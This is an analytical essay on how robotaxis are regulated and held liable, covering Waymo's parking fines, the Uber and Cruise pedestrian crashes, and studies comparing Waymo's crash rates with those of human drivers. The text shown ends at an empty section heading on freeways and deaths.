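Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines authorisation, licensing and enforcement in one national scheme. For each type of self-driving vehicle, the government authorises a company that takes responsibility for how it drives. A service with no human in charge also needs a licensed operator. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the Act treats it as a traffic infraction, and the regulator can take action against the company.

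The regulator can fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. It can also issue a redress notice, which requires the company to put right the harm the infraction caused or pay compensation for it. The harm can include inconvenience, so the power might cover a robotaxi that blocks a street for an hour without hitting anything. California has no close equivalent. The British government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so its fines are untested. Their effect will depend largely on the amounts ministers set in regulations.

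China relies more on permits, which cities grant first for testing and then for carrying passengers. National trial rules from 2021 list running a red light and driving against traffic among the grounds for ending a vehicle's road test. An American robotaxi that did either would ordinarily have received at most a ticket or a notice. Shenzhen's rules, in force since 2022, also make the owner or manager of a driverless car answer to the police for its violations, but without the penalty points a human driver would get.

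Losing permission to operate costs a company far more than a traffic fine. But a suspension leaves passengers without the service, so officials may hesitate to use it for minor faults.

### The fines that robotaxis already pay

Parking tickets can be issued without a driver present, and San Francisco has issued Waymo thousands of them. City records obtained for Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) show 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026. The fines for these 8,309 tickets totalled $957,008, or about $115 each. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that someone filmed a Waymo driving through the city in November 2026 with a ticket still on its windscreen.

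If the fines were changing Waymo's behaviour, the number of tickets per car should have fallen. It appears to have risen instead.

| Period | Parking tickets | Approximate number of cars | Tickets per car, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 300 | 2 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 800 | 5 |
| 2026, to mid-July | 4,131 | 1,200 | 6 |

The 2024 fleet figure comes from heise online's *Waymo*. The later figures, from Gazetteer SF, cover the whole Bay Area, including cars that may never enter San Francisco, so the rate within the city has probably risen more than the table shows. But each car may now carry more passengers and so stop more often. Tickets per drop-off would be a better measure, but nobody has published the number of drop-offs in the city.

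Waymo told The Washington Times (2025) that it gets most of its tickets after dropping someone off. The car stops in a restricted zone when the only alternatives are a busy road or a place far from the passenger's destination. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, blames the city for giving so much of the kerb to parked private cars. The criticism has some merit, because a taxi needs the kerb for a minute while a private car may occupy it all day. But 2,038 of the tickets were for stopping in spaces reserved for buses, and a blocked bus stop can force passengers to board from the road.

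Some of the violations look easy to prevent. Herger reports that Waymo got 577 tickets at one address near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at another two blocks away and 288 on Drumm Street in the financial district. These three places account for about 15% of the total. A human taxi driver would probably stop using a kerb after paying five fines there. Waymo could move its pick-up points, or the city could create a loading bay at each place.

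Austin's records show similar repetition on a smaller scale. Waymo received 83 parking tickets there from 2024 to July 2026, 64 of them for tow-away zones, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*. The fines came to $9,325. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* treats the pattern as a sign of a fault in the shared software. Waymo could equally have decided to accept the tickets. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it did not expect different treatment from other vehicle owners.

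### Why the fines have little effect

Koopman considers the San Francisco parking fines negligible for a company of Waymo's size, according to 快科技's *Waymo无人车18个月在旧金山吃了8300多张违停罚单* (2026). In the first half of 2026, they averaged about $2 a day for each car in the Bay Area fleet. Whether the fines deter Waymo from parking illegally depends more on what it would cost to park legally than on the company's wealth, since even a rich company has reason to avoid a fine if avoiding it is cheaper.

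Suppose the city tickets one illegal stop in 50. At $115 a ticket, each illegal stop costs Waymo $2.30 on average. If the nearest legal space is three minutes further on and the car earns $30 an hour, driving there costs $1.50 in lost time, and the passenger may resent the walk. Waymo could reasonably decide to keep stopping illegally. If the city ticketed three stops in 50, the average cost would rise to $6.90, and Waymo would have more reason to use the legal space. These figures are invented, but they show why more frequent tickets could work even if a $115 fine is trivial to Alphabet.

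The total in fines matters more when the remedy is new software, because software costs about the same to write for ten cars as for a thousand. Waymo's San Francisco fines come to around $620,000 a year, perhaps enough to employ two or three experienced engineers there. If fixing the problem takes a larger team, paying the tickets is cheaper. A taxi driver, by contrast, compares a $115 fine with a day's earnings and can change habits for free.

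The tickets also didn't prevent Waymo from expanding. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger service area on 14 August 2026, four weeks after the period covered by the fines. This was not special treatment, since human drivers don't get points for parking tickets either. But a regulator that made expansion conditional on a lower rate of blocked bus stops would give Waymo a much stronger reason to act than the fines do.

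### Unequal enforcement or a better remedy?

The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, argue that AB 1777 creates "unequal enforcement". Police can cite or even charge a person for a traffic violation, while a robotaxi company receives only a notice. The complaint is fair, even though the union has its members' jobs to protect. If a taxi driver had followed the Waymo through the illegal U-turn in San Bruno, only the taxi driver would have had to pay a fine, even under the system that began in July 2026.

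The usual reply is that fixing the software achieves more than a fine. A ticket might persuade one taxi driver to stop making illegal U-turns, while a software update can stop thousands of cars from making them. The San Bruno police seemed to agree when they said they hoped "reprogramming" would prevent a repeat. Waymo could also easily afford fines set at human levels. It would have to receive almost 4,000 tickets for moving violations, at $240 each, to match what it has already paid for parking in San Francisco.

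This is a good argument for corrective orders, but a notice leaves the company to decide what to change, and Waymo's updates for school buses and closed freeway lanes did not stop the violations. An order can keep a restriction in place until the company provides evidence that its fix works. It can also affect a company well beyond the regulator's territory, which no parking fine has come close to doing. Aguilar Prieto reported that Waymo paused freeway driving across the country after California's ban.

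Regulators would need a sensible threshold for such orders, and the points system for human drivers doesn't provide one. California presumes a driver to be a negligent operator at four points in a year. American drivers average about 13,500 miles a year, so that is about one point every 3,400 miles. Waymo was driving two million miles a week in October 2025, so at the same rate per mile it could have collected nearly 600 points a week before reaching the threshold. The human threshold is meant to identify unusually bad drivers, and would be far too lenient for a company that can correct every car at once. It would make more sense to act when several cars make the same mistake, even if the total is small.

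Fines would still be useful for isolated violations. An officer can write a citation in a few minutes, while a regulator may take months to establish a pattern. Each citation also creates a record that can be counted, and the company can contest it at a hearing. California could attach a modest fine to each notice and keep restrictions for repeated or dangerous faults, much as Britain's Act allows. But it would first have to require police to send notices directly to the DMV, because a fine would give companies a reason not to pass them on.

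## Who is held responsible when a driverless car badly hurts someone?

Notices and parking fines mostly deal with driving that injures nobody. When a car kills or badly injures someone, prosecutors can bring charges and the victim or their family can sue. Two older cases show how this works better than the Santa Monica collision, where the child's injuries were minor and the NTSB is still investigating. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, and in October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. Neither company paid a fine for how its car drove.

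### What Uber's car detected in Tempe

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. Uber's modified Volvo was approaching at 44 mph. The ADS was driving, and a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was nearly 110 metres away and could have stopped in about 28 metres.

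| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
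| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it neither braked nor alerted Vasquez for a full second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. Braking hard as soon as the software predicted the collision could have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 20.

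The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies thought the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

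That left Vasquez as the only safeguard. She looked down towards the centre console 23 times in the last three minutes, then again six seconds before the impact, and looked up with about one second left. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and people tend to stop watching a machine that has worked properly for that long.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little to keep them attentive. Lesser factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

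### Why prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter. Polk gave no reasons, and the letter came eight months before the NTSB published its findings. Polk also recommended that an expert work out what someone in the driver's seat could have seen, because the video of the crash was probably misleading. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much easier to see than it looked in the video.

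Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, saying she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she checked work messages on another, and that Uber had made a crash inevitable by removing the second employee from its cars. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports both accounts. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years from 28 July 2023 and left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour.

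Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, Fortune (2019) reported. The governor had already barred it from testing there.

Convicting Vasquez was defensible, since the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention, and nobody at the company was charged for that choice. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they barely controlled fails. Vasquez only partly fits this description, because she could have watched the road.

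### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light in central San Francisco. A woman was walking across the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at nearly 19 mph and ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

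Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state, Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Koopman (2024) is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, noting that the robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of its way in time. California law requires drivers to take due care around anyone in a crosswalk, including by slowing down. Koopman also argues that the robotaxi could still have stopped if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane.

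The published timings support Koopman. The robotaxi covered about 23 metres in the 2.9 seconds between the Nissan's impact and its own. A car braking hard from 17.6 mph stops in less than 5 metres. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to the Nissan's impact would have travelled 12 metres before braking and stopped about 7 metres short of the woman. Exponent wrote that even a robotaxi that reacted to that impact might not have avoided her, but Cruise blacked out parts of the report, which makes the claim hard to check. Exponent argues more convincingly that a human driver might not have expected her to land in their lane, or might have missed the impact because of glare or the windscreen pillar, although the robotaxi's camera did record it.

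The dragging is much harder to defend. At the moment of contact, the woman was so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg. The software estimated her position poorly and registered a collision with the side of the car. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal collision, but its response to a side collision was to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a labelling error in its map kept the software from accepting the spot as a place to stop.

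The car had been stopped for less than a tenth of a second when it started moving again with the woman underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and remote assistance staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

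Cruise had some reason to want its cars out of the road quickly, because the city had complained for months about robotaxis blocking traffic. Koopman proposes that the car stay still after a collision until a remote assistant has checked the scene, which would usually delay other drivers only briefly.

### What Cruise showed the regulators

By the next morning, Cruise had told more than 100 of its employees about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed the company's conduct for Cruise and General Motors. Staff met several agencies that day and planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event without describing the dragging. They expected officials to notice it and ask questions.

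The plan worked with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies, which saw the full video and discussed the dragging. In the meetings with NHTSA and the California DMV, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned what the officials might have missed. Quinn Emanuel could not establish exactly what the DMV saw. NHTSA received a copy of the video the same day, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written crash reports of 3 and 11 October. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a Standing General Order report on 3 November.

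The California Public Utilities Commission got the footage on 19 October, after asking for information. Bezawit Dilgassa, a commission analyst, swore that Cruise had not offered it to her earlier. Journalists saw a version that ended before the robotaxi hit anyone. Cruise's managers were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that left out the Nissan.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof of an intent to mislead. It did not interview the regulators, and its clients were the companies under review. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the review covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'.

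### What Cruise paid, and for what

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits | Unsafe driving and failure to disclose the dragging |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | 15 days of withholding information |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1,500,000 | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false record in a federal investigation |

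The three fines total $2,112,500, all for what Cruise told officials or left out. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the commission's fine was the maximum of $7,500 a day. Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) had also accused the company of misleading the public about its dealings with the commission.

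The $500,000 was a criminal fine. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reported in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier. Prosecutors agreed to drop the case if Cruise complied with a three-year agreement. NHTSA's order also required Cruise to report its cars' known traffic violations every 90 days, including those that had brought no citation.

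Cruise also faced consequences for its car's driving. It recalled 950 vehicles and settled with the injured woman, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million, roughly four to six times the combined fines.

The suspension cost Cruise more than any of these payments, and the driving was only part of the reason for it. The DMV's first reason was that the cars could not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, which would have justified a suspension even if Cruise had been completely open. But the DMV had the full video by 13 October and did not suspend Cruise until the 24th. In between, its officials accused Cruise of misleading them. Koopman thinks the handling of the disclosure was arguably the main reason the service closed. The timing supports this, although the DMV may also have needed those 11 days to study the crash.

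Cruise replaced its leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its passenger permit remained suspended after the commission's fine, NBC Bay Area reported. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

### Suing over the product or the driving

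Lawyers suing a robotaxi company often claim both that the company was negligent and that the car was defective, which is a product liability claim. In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. California also allows a claim that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

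The woman in San Francisco could have proposed Koopman's alternative, a car that waits for a remote assistant after a collision. Her lawyers would still have needed experts to explain the lidar data, the collision software and the map error, mostly from records that Cruise held. That expense makes sense for a claim worth millions, but nobody would spend $200,000 on software experts to recover $50,000 for a broken wrist.

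Federal law also bars plaintiffs from using an NTSB report as evidence in a claim for damages. The rule helps keep the board's investigations separate from disputes about blame, but it would have prevented Herzberg's family from using the report to show a jury what Uber's car detected and when.

A negligence claim can be much simpler when a human was driving. The jury asks whether a reasonably careful person would have driven that way. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". A jury would not need a software expert to agree. In Tempe, the plaintiffs could have argued that Vasquez was careless and that Uber was liable as her employer.

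When nobody is driving, the plaintiff has to show that someone other than a driver was careless, usually the company in how it designed, tested or supervised its cars. The plaintiff then needs much of the same engineering evidence as in a claim about a defective product.

A product claim can win a large award, but it can take years. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury put a third of the responsibility on Tesla. Tesla had said it did not have important data from the car, and the plaintiffs' expert had to recover it.

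Robotaxi claims often end in private settlements, as the Uber and Cruise cases did, and passengers usually agree to arbitration when they sign up. A cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, sued Waymo in San Francisco in June 2025 after a passenger getting out of one of its cars opened a door into her path. Hanki alleges that the car stopped where it should not have and that its system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists failed. Her case therefore raises both legal questions, one about driving and the other about a product.

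### Treating the computer as a driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman propose a simpler route, in which the law would treat the ADS as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If a human driving the same way would have been negligent, the computer driver would be negligent too, and its manufacturer would pay the damages. The software would not become a legal person or own anything. This resembles the rule that a delivery company must pay when its driver carelessly runs someone over.

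In the Cruise case, the woman's lawyers would point out that every driver owes a duty of care to people on the road, then play the video and argue that a careful driver who had just run someone over would have stayed put. Doctors would separate the injuries caused by the dragging from those caused by the Nissan and the Cruise car's first impact, and Cruise would pay for the dragging injuries. The lawyers would not have to explain why the software registered a side collision. If they also wanted damages for the Cruise car's first impact, they would have to show that a careful driver would have slowed down or braked earlier.

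Civil courts judge a driver's conduct against an objective standard, so a driver who honestly believed the road was clear is still liable if a reasonable person would have looked again. This weakens the objection that software cannot be careless because it has no awareness of risk.

Human drivers and their insurers pay for individual mistakes even after many years of good driving. Manufacturers could complain about paying on the same basis if their cars were much safer than people overall, but they would still benefit from being safer. A fleet that negligently injured a fifth as many people per mile as human drivers would face about a fifth as many claims.

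A human standard may also be too low for a machine that has sensors on every side and does not get tired. If Exponent is right that no reasonable human could have avoided the first impact in San Francisco, Cruise would owe nothing for that impact under this rule, even if a well-designed robotaxi could have stopped. The plaintiff could still bring a product claim for it. Widen and Koopman's rule works best as an addition to product liability, and would do harm if legislators adopted it as a replacement.

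It is also not always obvious who should pay. Waymo develops the software and runs the service, but other fleets may involve a carmaker, a software supplier and a local operator that cleans the sensors. The law could make the ADS manufacturer pay the victim first and then recover money from whoever was at fault. This would spare an injured pedestrian a dispute between three companies, although a small manufacturer would need enough insurance to cover the payment.

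The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would go further and make manufacturers pay for injuries from highly automated cars without proof of fault. Victims would get compensation more easily, but a company could have to pay even when its car was not at fault. Widen and Koopman's proposal is a smaller change and keeps the question of fault, which juries already know how to answer.

### Why criminal law fits badly

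Prosecutors, unlike civil plaintiffs, usually have to prove a guilty state of mind or gross carelessness. Vasquez was originally charged with negligent homicide, which in Arizona requires a failure to notice a serious risk, and that failure must depart grossly from what a reasonable person would do. Prosecutors could at least try to prove such a failure because they had video of Vasquez looking away from the road.

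A case against Uber would have had to combine decisions by many people. One group may have added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms, another may have worked on how the software tracked objects, and managers had cut the crew to one operator. Each decision could look reasonable to those who made it, particularly if they assumed another safeguard would work. Showing that several people were ordinarily careless doesn't necessarily prove that any one of them was grossly careless.

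Prosecutors have still won a homicide conviction against a company. The Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment started. A robotaxi company might face a similar charge if its managers knew that a specific fault could kill people and kept the cars running. The evidence published about Cruise doesn't show that anyone knew before the crash that a car might drive off with a person underneath it.

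Prosecutors can more easily find someone to charge when a human is at the wheel. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter. For a robotaxi, the nearest equivalent to a driver may be a remote assistant. If a child had died when the staff member in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals, prosecutors would have had a named person and a recorded mistake. It would be unfair to charge that person alone without asking why Waymo let a single answer send the car past the bus.

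Lying to regulators is much easier to prosecute. A crash report has a date, and emails and messages can show what the company knew when it filed. This helps explain why the only criminal charge against Cruise was over a report. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information about a self-driving vehicle or to give false information, with heavier penalties if the vehicle then kills or seriously injures someone. The law gives managers a strong reason to report dangerous faults, but a company that honestly reports the faults of a badly designed car has not committed that crime.

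## Do robotaxis crash less than people, and does that answer the complaint?

The Tempe and San Francisco crashes show how badly a driverless car can fail, but not how often. To measure that, researchers compare robotaxis' crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Only Waymo publishes the mileage they need. On ordinary city streets, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do, and outside researchers have found similar results. But people also complain that robotaxis break traffic laws, and crash rates don't measure that well because most violations don't cause a crash.

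### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
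| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. For example, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a 95% reduction, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had 3.

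The count of three could easily have been one or six by chance. A standard 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts a crash in this row only when a police report confirms the severity, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases belonged in this row, the count would double, but the reduction would still be 90%.

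The injury figure has barely changed as the fleet has grown. Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% in March, when the analysis covered 170 million miles. Waymo's biggest advantage is at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against 404 expected. It does least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169 expected. Because these make up nearly half of its injury crashes, it matters whether the Waymo car hit the other vehicle or was hit by it.

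### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash reports and official estimates of how far people drive in each county. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It counts the vehicles in crashes, because counting crashes would make human drivers look too safe. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has done equally badly, but it would look twice as dangerous compared with one crash per 200 miles.

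Two adjustments then raise the human benchmark. The first accounts for crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo multiplies the human injury-crash rate by 1.47 (100 ÷ 68). The estimate is national and may not be accurate for every city. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against its own cars.

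The other adjustment allows for where the cars drive. *Dynamic benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) divides a city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's driving done there. If people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 4. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), the weighting raised its benchmarks by between 18% and 29% when the company introduced it in 2024. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

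Both adjustments are reasonable, but both favour Waymo. Without them, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 540, assuming the location weighting still adds 29%. Waymo's 183 would then be 66% below the expected number instead of 82%.

### What outside researchers found

Waymo's staff chose these methods, and the company has an interest in the result. But it publishes its crash list and its miles by location, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. Two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, contacted Waymo about the data in 2024, prompting some of the changes the company made that October. One of that month's changes added several injury crashes to Waymo's total.

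The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies had filed under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024. After they removed duplicates, crashes on private land and crashes with a human driving, 736 incidents remained. The order then covered almost any contact, so many of these were trivial, and people rarely call the police over a scratch. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

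They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

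The comparison's weak point is the researchers' judgement of what people would report. They excluded 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor. If they had counted all of them, Waymo's rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate. For the two rates to match, about 139 of the 308 (45%) would have had to belong in the count. The researchers are unlikely to have misjudged that many, especially as they had already included every "maybe".

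Teoh and Kidd's study is also less independent than it looks. They relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the companies, nearly all of which had some details blacked out. They had also earlier worked with several Waymo researchers to write a checklist for such comparisons. The checklist is public and sensible, but a study with mileage from another source would be stronger evidence.

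The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco. These are their figures for human drivers, in injury crashes per million miles:

| City | IIHS figure | IIHS figure corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost all the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high, probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places across the bay, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is fairer for a taxi service, but it strongly affects the overall result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes. With the lower IIHS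 figure for that city, Waymo's overall reduction would be 71%.

Earlier studies found similar reductions over fewer miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. Waymo's researchers extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

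Another study, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, used liability claims, which reflect who was to blame better than crash counts do. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that in the study, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury over 25.3 million miles, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

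### Who hits whom from behind

A robotaxi could have few crashes of its own and still brake so abruptly that other drivers run into it. A second paper by Jang, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (November 2026), helps test this by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data and so can include every company. Jang had a language model sort the companies' descriptions of 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 into federal crash types, then compared the driverless incidents with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

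In a rear-end crash between human drivers, one car strikes and the other is struck, so the two roles are equally common. Robotaxis were the striking vehicle in about 12 serious rear-end crashes for every 100 in which they were struck (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). Left turns across oncoming traffic and single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, also made up a much smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

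Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit each other. If abrupt braking explained the lopsided ratio by adding to the crashes in which the robotaxi is struck, Waymos should be hit from behind more often. The estimate is based on only 13 crashes and does not quite rule out an equal rate, but it does not support the idea that Waymo's braking makes it a hazard to the cars behind.

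Jang also found a problem with the companies' descriptions. The contact points entered on the form showed that the robotaxi had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only 7 of these from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the form entries for the rear-end figure. IIHS researchers relied on the same kind of description to decide who had struck whom, so company wording may have influenced them too.

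### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be injured, while a robotaxi is often empty. In Jang's sample, 52% of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside. Injuries occurred in 14% of the crashes involving empty robotaxis, 44% of those involving occupied ones and 66% of those involving human-driven cars. Jang calculates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in severity between robotaxi and human-driver crashes.

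This exaggerates Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, but only partly accounts for it. Jang's percentages suggest that if Waymo's cars had always carried someone, they would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72% below the human benchmark. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys are also down by 82%.

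People may reasonably count an empty car as a safety benefit, because nobody has to risk injury on the way to collect a passenger, but the empty trip also adds traffic. If half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, roughly the share in California in September, it has about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger, including crashes on empty trips. That is still far below the human benchmark of 3.77, and the comparison is harsh on Waymo because human taxi drivers also travel without passengers.

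### Tesla and Zoox

The mileage comes from one company, so none of this shows that robotaxis in general are safe. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists ten Zoox crashes up to the end of 2024 that people would probably have reported to the police. Ten crashes would be about two and a half times the human rate if Zoox had driven one million miles, and a quarter of it if Zoox had driven ten million. Zoox has not published its mileage, so nobody outside the company can tell which is closer.

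Tesla's robotaxi service began six months after the period that IIHS studied. The company's total of 10 million miles would be enough for a useful first comparison, because human drivers would have had about 32 injury crashes over that distance, based on Waymo's Austin benchmark. But a human may have supervised some of those miles, which could make the robotaxis look much safer than they are.

Crash reports are hard to compare across companies. When nobody is in the driver's seat, Waymo enters "none" for the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting the reports marked "none" yields 455 Waymo incidents and one from any other company. A researcher who used that filter could mistake Waymo's data for the whole industry's.

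Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to make every company report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately, and to stop companies from blacking out whole crash descriptions. These reforms would take little work, since the companies already know how far their cars have driven.

### Freeways and deaths

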